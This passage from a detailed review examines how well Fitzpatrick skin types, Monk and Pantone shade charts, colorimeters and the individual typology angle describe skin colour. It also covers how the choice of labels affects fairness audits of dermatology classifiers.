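The defence of rough labels is most convincing when the problem is large. Wen and colleagues found one image of type VI skin among 2,436, and dark skin would still be scarce even if annotators had put a few dozen images in the wrong group. In the orthopaedic study, the program agreed exactly with a dermatologist on fewer than half of the figures but came within one type on 90.7%. The researchers argue that these errors hardly affect their conclusions because they combined the types in pairs. But mislabelled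 images could easily create or hide a small difference in accuracy between types III and IV.

The case for using Fitzpatrick types was also stronger in 2018, when auditors had fewer alternatives. An annotator can now compare a photograph with the ten Monk shades as easily as guess a Fitzpatrick type, so the need to label photographs after they are taken is no longer a reason to prefer the Fitzpatrick scale. Its remaining advantages are that dermatologists know it and existing datasets already use it. Shah and colleagues think fairness research should move to a scale that measures skin tone, while Alipour and colleagues still recommend including Fitzpatrick types in datasets so that researchers can check who is missing.

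## How closely does Fitzpatrick type follow measured skin colour, and do other scales do better?

When researchers measure skin colour with an instrument, they find that skin gets darker on average from type I to type VI, but that each type covers a wide range of colours. Among Black people, Fitzpatrick type is a poor guide to how dark a person's skin is. Charts of skin shades, such as the Monk scale, describe colour more directly, but they also have weaknesses.

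### Type and measured lightness

Sommers and colleagues compared Fitzpatrick type with measured skin colour in 446 women from Philadelphia and San Juan, Puerto Rico. They had recruited the women to study whether skin colour affects how well examiners detect injuries. Each woman chose one of six descriptions, from "very fair, always burns, never tans" to "dark brown or black, never burns". The researchers then measured the colour of her inner upper arm with a spectrophotometer. The descriptions mention colour as well as sunburn, so the answers should match the readings to some extent.

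The table shows the average skin lightness (L\*) of the women who chose each type, and the standard deviation, which measures how widely the readings vary around the average.

| Type | Women | Average L\* | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 21 | 68.0 | 2.5 |
| II | 54 | 65.1 | 6.0 |
| III | 143 | 60.3 | 8.5 |
| IV | 54 | 57.3 | 10.1 |
| V | 36 | 51.1 | 8.6 |
| VI | 138 | 42.8 | 5.8 |

The averages fall steadily, but the types overlap a lot. If the readings follow a bell curve, about two thirds of the type IV women have an L\* between 47 and 67, a range that includes the averages for types II, III and V.

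Across all 446 women, the correlation between type and lightness was −0.77, negative because higher types go with lower L\* values. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in type that lightness accounted for, about 60%. When Sommers and colleagues looked at racial groups separately, the correlation was −0.48 among White women, −0.52 among women with other identities and only −0.23 among Black women, for whom lightness accounted for about 5% of the variation in type.

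### How a strong correlation can hide a weak one

These results do not contradict each other, as a small invented example shows. Suppose eight people have the following lightness values and Fitzpatrick types, in the same order.

| | Lightness (L\*) | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Four lighter people | 70, 66, 62, 58 | II, III, III, II |
| Four darker people | 46, 42, 38, 34 | V, VI, VI, V |

Within each group of four, the correlation between type and colour is exactly zero. In the lighter group, for example, the lightest and darkest people are both type II. The correlation across all eight people is −0.89 only because everyone in the lighter group has a lower type than everyone in the darker group.

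Among the women in Philadelphia and San Juan, too, most of the overall correlation came from the difference between light-skinned women, who chose low types, and dark-skinned women, who chose high ones. Of the Black women, 71% chose type VI, which left little variation in type to correlate with lightness. Even a good label correlates less strongly with colour in a group of people with fairly similar skin, so the correlation of −0.23 probably makes the scale look a little worse than it is. However, the White women's skin also covered a limited range of colours, and their correlation was twice as strong.

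Types I and II together are much lighter than types V and VI together, so an audit that compares the two groups does compare light skin with dark skin. Differences in performance among dark tones are harder to detect. About two thirds of the type VI women have an L\* between 37 and 49, again assuming a bell curve, and a person can notice a difference of about 1. A classifier that worked well at 49 and badly at 37 would get a single middling result for type VI, and the auditor would not know that it worked worse for the patients with the darkest skin.

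The women's answers reflected more than skin colour. Sommers and colleagues found that lightness, yellowness, recent sunburn and race together accounted for 72% of the variation in the type women chose. Among women with the same measured colour and recent sunburn history, Black women chose a type about 1.4 steps higher than White women. The wording may explain some of this gap, since a woman who calls herself Black might pick the description with the word "black" in it regardless of her measured colour.

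### Results from other groups of people

The earlier studies that Sommers and colleagues review also found problems with the descriptions. In one, 114 of 270 people from several racial groups gave answers about colour, burning and tanning that fitted no type, and the melanin readings did not agree with types III to VI. The California survey, in which 59% of Black adults fitted none of the descriptions, had the same problem on a larger scale. In a national sample of 2,656 people, type correlated with sun sensitivity at 0.35 among White participants, 0.27 among Mexican Americans and 0.09 among Black participants. So among Black people, type was a weak guide to the skin's reaction to the sun as well as to its colour.

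Other studies found much closer matches. Among 350 Mexican American and Puerto Rican people, type had a correlation of 0.88 with measured melanin. *Validity of a Self-Assessment Skin Tone Palette Compared to a Colorimeter* (Martin, Zaman and colleagues, 2023) reports that the researchers in that study reworded the descriptions to suit the participants better, which may explain the close match. *Seeing Skin Tone Differently* (Sooriyaarachchi, Proulx and colleagues, 2026) reports a correlation of −0.88 between the types that 52 people in Canada gave themselves and colorimeter readings from their foreheads. But the team had deliberately invited people with very light and very dark skin, and having many people at both extremes raises the correlation, as in the invented example. Several participants also felt that six types were too few and gave answers such as 2.5.

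*Reply*, in which researchers respond to criticism of their work on optical heart-rate sensors, disputes the claim that Fitzpatrick type is well known to correlate weakly with skin colour. Two of the three sources that the critics cited had not tested the Fitzpatrick scale, and the researchers could trace the claim to only one study, of 43 Thai volunteers. They pointed to several studies in which visual ratings of skin matched instrument readings. These studies support using rough visual ratings in mixed groups, but not using type to tell one dark tone from another.

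Martin and colleagues also found a problem with questions about tanning. They measured melanin on the forearms of 188 people, mostly students in Arizona, and asked how deeply they tanned. People who said they did not tan had the highest average melanin reading, 51.5, compared with 50.2 for deep tanners and 46.4 for mild tanners. Martin and colleagues think the non-tanners included both very fair people who cannot tan and dark-skinned people who do not try to.

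### Four methods on the same patients

The most thorough recent comparison is by Weir and colleagues at Memorial Sloan Kettering. Their 64 patients included 10 to 12 people of each Fitzpatrick type. The team examined 1,329 spots on their skin, 644 of them lesions and 685 patches of normal skin at 11 fixed places, from the forehead to the sole of the foot. Two raters compared each spot with the ten shades of the Monk scale and with the Pantone SkinTone Guide, 138 physical swatches that differ in lightness and in how red or yellow they are. The team also took three colorimeter readings at each of about 500 normal spots on 47 patients.

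They first checked whether the two raters chose the same shades, using a version of Cohen's kappa that gives partial credit for near misses. Kappa is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. It was 0.75 for the Monk scale, and 0.80 on the abdomen, inner arm and forearm. For Pantone it was 0.45 for lightness and 0.37 for undertone, probably because it is hard to choose among so many similar swatches. The colorimeter's repeated readings were almost identical, with an agreement of 0.98 on a comparable measure. Only one dermatologist assigned each patient's Fitzpatrick type, so the study could not measure agreement on that scale.

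The team then checked whether spots with the same label had similar measured colours. If a scale describes colour well, the readings for each category should form a tight cluster, away from the others. The **Davies–Bouldin index** compares the spread of the clusters with the distance between them. For any two categories i and j, it takes the ratio

R = (sᵢ + sⱼ) / dᵢⱼ

where s is the typical distance of a category's readings from its average colour, and d is the distance between the two average colours. If each category has a spread of 4 and the averages are 8 apart, R is 1. If the averages are only 1 apart, R is 8. The index finds the highest R for each category, meaning the one for the category it is easiest to confuse with, and averages these values. Lower is better.

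| Scale | Categories | Agreement between raters (kappa) | Davies–Bouldin index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monk | 10 | 0.75 | 2.70 |
| Pantone | 138 | 0.45 lightness, 0.37 undertone | 7.59 |
| Fitzpatrick | 6 | one rater only | 10.59 |

Fitzpatrick types had the worst Davies–Bouldin score, and types IV to VI overlapped most. Part of the reason is that each patient had one type for the whole body, from the sole of the foot to the forehead, while the raters chose a new Monk shade for every spot. But Fitzpatrick types also scored worst at most individual body sites, so there must be other reasons. Pantone's score may look worse than it should, because its 138 swatches are necessarily close together, which makes d small.

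All three scales did poorly on a second measure, the silhouette index, scoring close to 0. The index compares each reading's average distance from readings with the same label and from those in the nearest other category. A score close to 1 means the reading clearly belongs in its category, and 0 means it would fit equally well in the neighbouring one. So the Monk scale matched measured colour better than the Fitzpatrick scale did, but neither divided skin into distinct groups of colours.

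### What the labels reveal about a classifier

Auditors want a label that reveals differences in how a classifier behaves. Weir and colleagues ran the melanoma classifier ADAE on 587 presumably benign lesions and compared its scores between Fitzpatrick types and between Monk shades. They used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between two groups in the share of lesions that score below any given value. For example, if 40% of the lesions in one group and 65% in another score below 5, and the gap is smaller at every other value, the statistic is 0.25.

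Scores were similar across Fitzpatrick types except for type VI, and across Monk shades except for shades 8 and 9, which had higher average scores. The statistic rose as the compared groups got further apart in colour, and it rose more steeply for Monk shades than for Fitzpatrick types. Weir and colleagues conclude that the Monk scale may be better at revealing unequal performance. On benign lesions, higher scores mean more false alarms at a given threshold, so an auditor using Monk shades might have noticed sooner that the darkest-skinned patients faced this risk.

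The evidence for this is weak, because only 27 lesions were on shade 8 skin and 11 on shade 9. Patients could have up to 13 lesions in the study, so those 11 might have come from one person. Small groups also produce large gaps by chance. If the classifier treated all skin alike, the statistic would still average roughly 0.3 between the 11 lesions on shade 9 and the 53 on shade 1, but only about 0.13 between the 99 type VI and 92 type I lesions. Some of the steeper rise for the Monk scale is therefore probably noise, and a larger study would be needed to show how much.

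Ulrich, Zink and colleagues (2025) also got better results with Monk shades in *Beyond Fitzpatrick*. Their program measured skin colour in body scans of 214 patients in Munich and converted it into a Monk shade and a Fitzpatrick type. The Monk shade matched the researchers' label for 89% to 92% of images, whereas the Fitzpatrick type matched for 20% of faces and fewer than 1% of arms. Most patients had medium skin tones, though, and when every shade counted equally, the Monk figure fell to 66% to 68%.

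### The choice of scale changes who counts as dark

Lipnick, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of methods for characterizing skin pigment diversity in research cohorts*, used several scales on the same 789 people in San Francisco, some healthy volunteers and some intensive-care patients. Because pulse oximeters can be less accurate on dark skin, they wanted to know how many dark-skinned people a study had actually included. They divided each visual scale into approximate thirds, "light", "medium" and "dark".

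On the Fitzpatrick scale, 26% of participants had dark skin (types V and VI), compared with 16% on the Monk scale (the three darkest shades). Of the participants classed as dark on the Fitzpatrick scale, 41% were only medium on the Monk scale. The team also measured the individual typology angle (ITA), which combines lightness and yellowness and is lower for darker skin. With the usual cutoff of −30°, 14% of participants had dark skin, and with a stricter cutoff of −50°, 7% did.

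A company could therefore report that either a quarter or 7% of the same test participants had dark skin. An audit has the same problem, because a classifier's error rate for "dark skin" depends on who is included in that group. If errors are most common on the very darkest skin, a group made up of types V and VI will usually have a lower error rate than one chosen with a strict cutoff.

Lipnick and colleagues based the Fitzpatrick types in this study on a printed chart of six colours rather than on questions about sunburn. There is no official chart, so they used one that circulates online. Its lightest colour had an L\* of 85.8 and its darkest 15.9. In Philadelphia and San Juan, the women who chose type I averaged 68.0 on the inner arm and those who chose type VI averaged 42.8, so the chart's lightest colour was far lighter, and its darkest far darker, than the skin of most people who choose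 those types.

The steps between the colours on such charts are also uneven. Bernat, Bromberg and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying the spectrum*, compared common skin scales with 15,256 skin measurements from 2,113 people in eight countries. On the Fitzpatrick chart they chose as typical, types I to IV were about 10 units of L\* apart, but types V and VI were about 30 apart. Raters matching skin that falls between V and VI have to choose a shade that is much too light or much too dark.

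### The case for replacing the Fitzpatrick scale

Dermatologists had called for a change before most of these comparisons appeared. Okoji, Taylor and Lipoff (2021) published *Equity in skin typing: why it is time to replace the Fitzpatrick scale*, and in the same year Goon and colleagues called the scale "neither correct nor adequate" for skin of colour. The argument is partly about fairness, since a scale with several categories for white skin and two for everyone else gives more weight to differences among light-skinned people. It is also practical, because doctors and researchers need a scale designed to describe skin colour.

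Sommers and colleagues proposed separating the two things the scale combines. A doctor would measure a patient's skin colour, ask how the skin reacts to the sun, and judge the risk from each. This would solve the problem that the scale has no category for Black people who burn. It would also suit audits, where only colour matters, while doctors choosing a first dose of ultraviolet light could keep asking about sunburn.

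*Colorimetric Scale for Skin of Color*, a 2023 editorial, suggests a new set of named colours for skin ranging from light beige to dark brown. It points out that many clinicians, including forensic pathologists, describe skin by the patient's race or ethnicity, and that named colours would give them an alternative.

Computing researchers have mostly turned to the Monk scale, which Google adopted in 2022. It was designed by Ellis Monk, a Harvard sociologist who studies how skin tone affects the way people are treated. Schumann, Olanubi and colleagues (2023) explain in *Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML Fairness* that its ten shades were meant as a compromise between six types, which capture little detail, and the 36 tiles of the older von Luschan chart, whose neighbouring shades raters struggle to tell apart. Lipnick and colleagues' measurements support the point about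 the von Luschan chart, since ten pairs of neighbouring tiles were too similar for people to distinguish. Practised observers can still use a long chart well, though. Martin and colleagues cite a study of 246 volunteers in which two observers matched skin to von Luschan tiles and the correlation with measured melanin was 0.95.

### Weaknesses of the shade charts

Weir and colleagues could find no public document that explains how Monk chose the ten shades or the spacing between them. They report that in the published validation, people from several ethnic groups judged whether the scale seemed inclusive, but the shades were not compared with measured skin. Lipnick and colleagues found that the two lightest shades are much closer in colour than most neighbouring shades are, so a difference of "two shades" does not represent a fixed change in colour.

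Some of the Monk scale's ten shades may match hardly anyone. Bernat and colleagues found that only three were close to skin colours in their collection. Their comparison used only forehead measurements, and none of the eight countries in the collection is in sub-Saharan Africa, so some of the dark shades that seemed to match nobody might match people there. But Sommers and colleagues put the normal range of skin lightness at 20 to 85, and the scale's lightest and darkest shades, at 94.3 and 14.7, fall outside it. Those two shades are also outside the range that many printers can reproduce, so paper copies may differ from one clinic to another.

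A colour mismatch matters less if raters treat the shades as examples, as Schumann and colleagues describe them, and not as exact matches. But then the labels depend on the raters' judgement. Schumann and colleagues, who include Monk, asked five photographers in India and five in the United States to label the same photographs. The two groups differed significantly on three images, and in the two cases described in detail the Indian photographers chose lighter shades. Chance alone could produce a couple of such differences across dozens of images, but larger groups of trained annotators in five regions also labelled skin in systematically different ways.

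The Monk scale does not always produce more agreement between raters than the Fitzpatrick scale. In *Validity of two subjective skin tone scales*, three annotators rated photographs of 90 hospital patients' faces on both scales. On the main measure, agreement was 0.66 for Fitzpatrick and 0.64 for Monk, and one pair of annotators agreed far less than another on both. The patients also rated themselves, and tended to choose shades nearer the ends of each scale than the annotators did. Raters at Memorial Sloan Kettering worked under more controlled conditions, comparing the chart with the skin itself in standard lighting, so the two results probably show how much the conditions matter.

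Matches made with the Pantone guide depend heavily on lighting. Two surfaces that reflect different mixes of wavelengths can look identical in one light and different in another, an effect called metamerism. Bernat and colleagues found that many of the Pantone chips reflect much more deep red light than skin does. A chip may therefore match a patient's skin under daylight-type lamps but not under an incandescent bulb, which gives off proportionally more red light. Two clinicians working under different lamps could choose different chips for the same patient.

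### Weaknesses of instruments

A colorimeter doesn't rely on raters' judgement, and it avoids most lighting problems because it supplies its own light. Weir and colleagues needed only a few seconds per spot and little staff training. But the devices can't measure skin colour in existing photographs, and they are expensive. Sooriyaarachchi and colleagues give prices of about $1,500 for the Nix Spectro 2, $8,500 for the Delfin SkinColorCatch and $10,000 for a Konica Minolta spectrophotometer that laboratories often use.

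Instruments can also give different readings of the same skin. Sooriyaarachchi and colleagues measured the foreheads of their 52 participants with both the Nix and the Delfin. Each device gave nearly the same result when they repeated a measurement, but ITA readings from the Nix averaged about 36° lower (darker) than those from the Delfin. One participant who reported being type I, the palest, had a Nix reading of −32°, which counts as "dark". Nix readings put nine people in the very dark range (below −50°), compared with two for the Delfin.

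Under the FDA's draft guidance on pulse oximeters, at least 12.5% of test participants should have skin that dark. For a group of 52, that means seven people, so this group would meet the threshold with one device but not the other. The Nix readings are probably the inaccurate ones, since Lipnick and colleagues found practically the same spread of ITA values with the Delfin as with the more expensive Konica Minolta. A researcher with only one device would not be able to detect the discrepancy.

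The melanin index, another common reading, has a similar problem. It estimates the amount of pigment from the light that skin reflects at certain wavelengths. Bernat and colleagues point out that manufacturers use different wavelengths and formulas, so readings from two brands are not directly comparable.

The named ranges of ITA, such as "tan" and "dark", also have a history much like that of Fitzpatrick type. Weir and colleagues explain that the original four categories came from more than 35,000 measurements of people of European ancestry. Researchers later added "brown" and "dark". The "light" category spans 14° (41° to 55°), while the people Lipnick and colleagues classified as "dark" had readings spanning 46° (−30° to −76°). Nearly half of those people were below −50°, so Lipnick and colleagues suggest using that as the cutoff. Weir and colleagues avoided the categories and used the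 angle itself.

### Red and yellow skin

The Fitzpatrick and Monk scales both run from light to dark, but skin of the same lightness can be redder or yellower. In *Beyond Skin Tone*, Thong, Joniak and Xiang (2023) of Sony AI describe this second property with the **hue angle**:

h = arctan(b\* / a\*)

a\* is redness and b\* is yellowness. On skin, a hue angle near 0° is red and one near 90° is yellow, with 55° as the dividing line. Suppose two people both have L\* = 62 and b\* = 16, but one has a\* = 8 and the other a\* = 14. Their hue angles are about 63° and 49°, so the first has yellowish skin and the second reddish skin, and most people would see the difference. Their ITA is identical because ITA does not include a\*. The researchers who invented ITA in 1991 acknowledged that they had left out redness and that other populations might need it.

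Thong and colleagues applied both measures to two popular collections of face photographs. Light, reddish skin made up 47% of one and 53% of the other, while dark, yellowish skin made up 6% and 5%. Checking lightness alone would show that dark skin is scarce, but not that dark, yellowish skin is scarcer still. When they changed the skin colour in pictures, programs that describe faces tended to rate faces with lighter skin as more feminine and those with redder skin as more likely to be smiling.

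Their tests used faces, so they leave open whether hue affects a melanoma classifier. It could, since a program that uses the colour around a mole has to separate the lesion from skin of any tint. An audit by hue would be hard with the images now available. If an auditor has ten type V patients, splitting them into reddish and yellowish skin may leave groups of five, which are too small to give a reliable error rate.

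## How reliably can Fitzpatrick type be read from a photograph?

Two dermatologists looking at the same photograph choose the same Fitzpatrick type only about half the time, and a photograph can't show how the skin burns. Large groups of trained amateurs agree with dermatologists about as well as dermatologists agree with each other. Software that calculates a type from the colours in the picture does much worse.

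A doctor assigning a Fitzpatrick type in person can ask about sunburn, look at the patient's hair and eyes, and see skin on several parts of the body. Someone estimating the type from a photograph sees only one body part in one light, and a rash or mole may fill most of the picture. The dermatologists who labelled images for the 2022 study by Groh and colleagues warned that, for this reason, their labels would not always match a type assigned in person.

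### How often dermatologists agree

Groh and colleagues asked three dermatologists to label 320 photographs from dermatology textbooks. Any two of them chose the same type for 50% to 55% of the images and came within one type of each other for 92% to 94%.

The higher figure is less impressive than it looks, because most of the images were type II or III. If the first two dermatologists had assigned types at random, in the proportions they used, they would have agreed on about 22% of the images and been within one type of each other on more than half.

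The two dermatologists' disagreements matter most where images are scarce. The second labelled 30 images type VI, 17 of which the first labelled type V. The first labelled only 13 images type VI. Merging types V and VI narrows the gap proportionally, but the first dermatologist still has 57 dark-skinned images and the second has 78. An auditor using the first dermatologist's labels would test a classifier on a smaller and probably darker group of patients than an auditor using the second's.

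### How crowds label images

Dermatologists' time is expensive, so the people who build large datasets usually hire annotators without medical training. For Fitzpatrick 17k, Groh and colleagues used the labelling company Scale AI, which collected labels for each image until they agreed well enough, weighting each annotator's labels by past accuracy. It measured accuracy on 312 images that a dermatologist had labelled, and the table shows the results.

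| Type chosen by the dermatologist | Images | Annotators chose the same type | Annotators came within one type |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 10 | 49% | 79% |
| II | 100 | 38% | 84% |
| III | 98 | 25% | 71% |
| IV | 47 | 26% | 71% |
| V | 44 | 34% | 85% |
| VI | 13 | 59% | 83% |

The annotators did only a little better on types III and IV than the 17% expected from guessing at random among six types. They did best at the two ends of the scale, but those rows cover just 23 images. The labels they were compared against were also one dermatologist's judgment. That dermatologist's counts for each type are almost identical to those of the first dermatologist in the 2022 study, so this was probably the same person, who rarely assigned type VI.

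The 2022 study tested crowds more thoroughly on the 320 textbook images. Scale AI collected at least 378 labels for each image, and the combined label matched each dermatologist on 48% to 58% of the images, about as often as the dermatologists matched each other. This is the main evidence that crowds can replace experts. When Groh and colleagues drew smaller samples from this crowd, the correlation between the crowd's labels and the first dermatologist's was 0.74 with three labels per image and 0.84 with twelve, and it levelled off near 0.88. The images in Fitzpatrick 17k have only about four Scale AI labels each, so the labels that auditors download are probably less reliable than the combined labels tested in the study.

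A second company, Centaur Labs, used stricter rules. It counted an annotator's labels only after the annotator had matched the reference label on at least 40% of 25 images, and it stopped counting them if the annotator's score on the latest 50 images fell below 40%. An image received its final label when one type was three votes ahead of every other. For example, if the first five votes are III, IV, III, III and III, type III leads by four votes to one and becomes the label. If no type had that lead after 20 votes, the image received the type with the most votes.

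Centaur's labels correlated with the dermatologists' at 0.83 to 0.88, as high as the dermatologists' correlations with each other. But correlation shows only whether two sets of labels put the images in roughly the same order from light to dark, not whether they assign the same types. Centaur's crowd labelled 81 of the textbook images type I, while the first two dermatologists labelled 10 and 16 as type I.

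The same thing happened when both companies labelled the whole of Fitzpatrick 17k. Scale AI's annotators put 2,947 images in type I, and Centaur's put 5,561 there. The ratio of light skin (types I and II) to dark skin (types V and VI) is 3.6 with Scale AI's labels and 4.7 with Centaur's.

The two crowds differed by more than one type on about 9% of the images. Groh and colleagues showed the three dermatologists 70 of these images and 70 on which the crowds had roughly agreed. The dermatologists' labels correlated with one another at 0.83 to 0.87 on the easier images but only at 0.59 to 0.66 on the disputed ones, and the crowds' labels matched theirs even less closely. Groh and colleagues sensibly recommend sending disputed images to experts, but the experts will often disagree about them too.

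Crowds can also catch experts' mistakes. Annotators at Centaur could report images they thought were mislabelled, and for 12 of the textbook images they were confident that the first dermatologist was wrong. For five of these, the second dermatologist and both crowds had also chosen a neighbouring type.

### Calculating a type from the pixels

Software can label a million images at almost no cost. The usual method relies on the **individual typology angle** (ITA), which the previous section used as a measure of skin colour. After trying to separate healthy skin from the lesion, hair and background, a program averages the lightness (L\*) and yellowness (b\*) of the remaining pixels and calculates

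ITA = arctan((L\* − 50) / b\*) × 180 / π

Multiplying by 180/π converts the result to degrees. The angle is 0° for skin with a lightness of 50, positive for lighter skin and negative for darker skin.

The program then looks up the angle in a table of Fitzpatrick types, and researchers have published several such tables. Groh and colleagues (2021) compared two, one they adapted from *Estimating Skin Tone and Effects on Classification Performance in Dermatology Datasets* (Kinyanjui, Odonga and colleagues, 2019) and one they made by choosing the cutoffs that best reproduced the crowd labels in Fitzpatrick 17k. Alipour, Burke and Courtney (2026) used a third in *Limitations of ITA for Skin Type Estimation Under Uncontrolled Imaging Conditions*.

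| Type | Adapted from Kinyanjui and colleagues | Fitted to Fitzpatrick 17k | Used by Alipour and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | above 55° | above 40° | above 55° |
| II | 41° to 55° | 23° to 40° | 41° to 55° |
| III | 28° to 41° | 12° to 23° | 28° to 41° |
| IV | 19° to 28° | 0° to 12° | 10° to 28° |
| V | 10° to 19° | −25° to 0° | −30° to 10° |
| VI | 10° or below | −25° or below | below −30° |

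If the healthy skin in a photograph has L\* = 60 and b\* = 18, the angle is arctan(10 / 18), or about 29°. This is type III in the first and third tables and type II in the second. The tables differ more for darker skin. An angle of 5° is type VI in the first table, type IV in the second and type V in the third.

Suppose someone photographs the same skin in slightly dimmer light, so that L\* falls from 60 to 55 and b\* stays the same. The angle drops to about 15.5°, and the patient's assigned type changes from III to V in the first table, from II to III in the second and from III to IV in the third.

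The cutoffs fitted to Fitzpatrick 17k put 70% of that dataset's images within one type of the crowd label, compared with 53% for the other table. But the fitted cutoffs also reflect the lighting of those photographs and the habits of those annotators, so there is little reason to expect them to work well on another collection.

The program in the 2022 study also had trouble finding the healthy skin. It kept pixels within a range of typical skin colours and often failed to remove white underwear from pictures of dark-skinned patients, which made their skin seem lighter. Even after Groh and colleagues adjusted the cutoffs to fit the dermatologists' labels, the program matched those labels on only 27% to 40% of the textbook images. Its correlation with the labels was 0.52 to 0.57, but close to zero on the 70 disputed images.

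### What calculated labels did to audits

Kinyanjui and colleagues used ITA to audit classifiers on two popular collections: 10,015 dermoscopic images from the ISIC archive and 4,467 ordinary photographs of 136 skin diseases. They trained a program to find the healthy skin, sorted the images into eight bands from "very light" to "dark", and measured how often a classifier named the right disease in each band. Most images had angles between 34.5° and 48°, which corresponds to light skin, and they found no clear link between skin tone and accuracy.

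Kinyanjui and colleagues found a slope of zero between skin tone and accuracy for the ISIC images. For the ordinary photographs, accuracy fell by about 0.2 percentage points for each degree of ITA towards lighter skin, and the confidence interval excluded zero, so if there was any trend it favoured darker skin. They did not treat this as a meaningful trend and asked for more varied data. Later papers have not always reported the result accurately. *CAMEO* (Attia and Mukherjee, 2026) cites work by Kinyanjui's team as evidence of accuracy gaps across Fitzpatrick types, although the 2019 paper found no such gaps and sorted its images by ITA.

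Kalb, Kushibar and colleagues (2023) showed in *Revisiting Skin Tone Fairness in Dermatological Lesion Classification* that a calculated label may have little to do with a patient's skin. They compared four published ITA methods on the same 10,015 ISIC images, with the same cutoffs. The methods differed in how they found healthy skin. For example, one used the program from Kinyanjui's team, and another took eight small squares from around the edge of the picture and kept the lightest.

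These two methods hardly agreed on which patients had dark skin. Kinyanjui's program classed most of the squares method's type VI images as type II, and the squares method classed all of the program's type V and VI images as type I.

Part of the disagreement came from how the formula handles negative values of b\*, which occur in photographs with a bluish tint. For a bright, bluish image with L\* = 70 and b\* = −5, the formula gives arctan(20 / −5), or about −76°, which is type VI. The arctan2 function, which takes the signs of both numbers into account, gives 104°, which is type I. When Kalb and colleagues made only this change to the squares method, about 22% of all the images moved from a darker type to type I.

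Only eight images came out as type IV or darker by both Kinyanjui's program and the corrected squares method. A dermatologist judged that these were probably dark photographs of skin of type III or lighter. Kalb and colleagues concluded that the collection presumably has no images of types IV to VI. If so, the flat line that Kinyanjui's team found for the ISIC images covers only shades of light skin, and it is not evidence that the classifier works equally well on dark skin.

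False labels are a particular danger when dark skin is rare. Imagine a collection with 9,950 images of light skin and 50 of dark skin, and a program that labels all 50 correctly but mistakes 1% of the light ones for dark. The program is right 99% of the time, but about 100 of the 150 images it puts in the "dark" group, the one the auditor cares most about, will show light skin. The 1,407 ISIC images that *A Generative AI Approach for Reducing Skin Tone Bias* lists as types V and VI come from a similar calculation, so some of them may also show light skin in poor light.

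Kalb and colleagues also tested how the choice of labeling method affected an audit by grouping one classifier's predictions according to three versions of the label. With Kinyanjui's program, accuracy fell from type I to type IV. With the squares method, it was lowest for types I and VI. With the corrected squares method, it was lowest for type I and tended to rise for darker types. Depending on the method, an auditor could have reported that the same classifier was biased against darker skin or against lighter skin.

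### Checking the labels against the patients

Annotators can agree on a patient's Fitzpatrick type and still be wrong, since they could all give the same type to two patients whose clinical types differ. To find out how often these labels are wrong, researchers need photographs of patients whose clinical type they know.

Weir and colleagues asked 1,327 users of a Centaur Labs app, about a third of them medical students, to estimate Fitzpatrick types from dermoscopic images of 618 lesions. The images came from patients in New York whose clinical type was known. The users first completed a tutorial with examples of every type, and the best could win money. Their combined label matched the clinical type for 55.8% of the images. It was right for 79.6% of type VI images and 74.2% of type I, but for only 46.3% of type II (Anna's type) and 36.1% of type IV (Ben's).

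More annotators would probably not have helped, because each image already had about 27 labels that counted, and the gains in the 2022 study had mostly levelled off at that number. About one person in three gets a different clinical type when asked the same questions a few months later, so even a perfect annotator would not have reached 100%. Close-ups of single lesions may also be harder to judge than ordinary photographs, which show more skin.

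Weir and colleagues also compared ITA calculated from images of normal skin with colorimeter readings from the same places. This is a fairer test than comparing ITA with Fitzpatrick type, because ITA and the colorimeter both measure colour. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the two agreed at 0.00 to 0.19, depending on the dermatoscope's lighting mode. Repeated colorimeter readings agreed with each other at 0.98, so the mismatch came from the images. Weir and colleagues suspect the lighting modes and each camera's colour processing.

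ITA does no better on ordinary photographs. Alipour and colleagues cut 920 patches of healthy skin by hand from PAD-UFES-20, a Brazilian collection with Fitzpatrick types assigned by dermatologists, and used ITA to calculate a type for each patch. The result matched the dermatologist's type for 22.9% of the patches. Labelling every patch type II would have matched 51.3%. The average angles were 49° for type I, 45° for type II, 43° for type III and 44° for type IV, so no set of cutoffs could have separated these four types. This is partly because people of different Fitzpatrick types can have the same skin colour. Because the patches were cut by hand, the errors can't be explained by software misclassifying hair or the lesion as healthy skin.

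The collection had only 12 patches of type V and three of type VI, too few to say much about dark skin. Benčević, Šojo and Galić (2025), in *Skin Color Measurement from Dermatoscopic Images*, avoided this shortage by using 10,000 computer-generated images with known melanin content and 18 kinds of lighting. Three ITA methods put the skin in the right one of six types 27% to 29% of the time, averaged over the types, even though one of them had perfect outlines of the lesions. For the method with perfect outlines, melanin explained 50% of the variation in the angles, and adding lighting raised the figure to 72%, so lighting accounted for a good part of the variation.

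### Neural networks that name the type

Researchers can also train a neural network on images with known types so that it learns to allow for the lighting. Benčević and colleagues tried this with their simulated images, and the network was right 72% of the time, far more often than any ITA method. But they trained and tested it on images from the same simulator and did not check whether it works on real photographs.

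People have to label real photographs, and a network trained on those labels learns the annotators' habits as well as the skin's features. *Artificial Intelligence Predicts Fitzpatrick Skin Type, Pigmentation, Redness, and Wrinkle Severity* (Draelos, Kesty and Kesty, 2025), for example, used 3,662 images that a single dermatologist had labelled. A network that copied this dermatologist perfectly would probably disagree with another dermatologist about half the time.

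The accuracy figures for such programs range from almost zero to almost perfect. The highest is in a 2025 paper on measuring psoriasis by Stothers and colleagues. *Fitzpatrick Thresholding for Skin Image Segmentation* claims that networks trained on Fitzpatrick 17k can now name the skin type with more than 95% accuracy, and concludes that labelling images is no longer a bottleneck. It cites the 2021 paper that introduced the dataset, but in that paper Groh and colleagues trained a network to name skin diseases, not skin types. A program could also hardly match the labels 95% of the time when the people who make such labels match each other about half the time.

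| Program | Compared with | Exact match |
|---|---|---|
| Colour measurement in body scans (Ulrich and colleagues) | Two researchers' labels for the same images | 20% for faces, under 1% for arms |
| GPT-4o, a general AI model (*Skin color representation in orthopedic literature*) | One dermatologist's labels for the same figures | 46% |
| Neural network (Benčević and colleagues) | Known melanin in simulated images | 72% |
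| Networks trained on Fitzpatrick 17k (Stothers and colleagues) | Not given, and the cited paper has no such test | "> 95%" |

The programs in the table were tested on different images and against different standards, so their accuracy figures can't be used to rank them. An accuracy figure means little without the standard it was measured against. None of these programs was tested against Fitzpatrick types based on patients' answers about sunburn.

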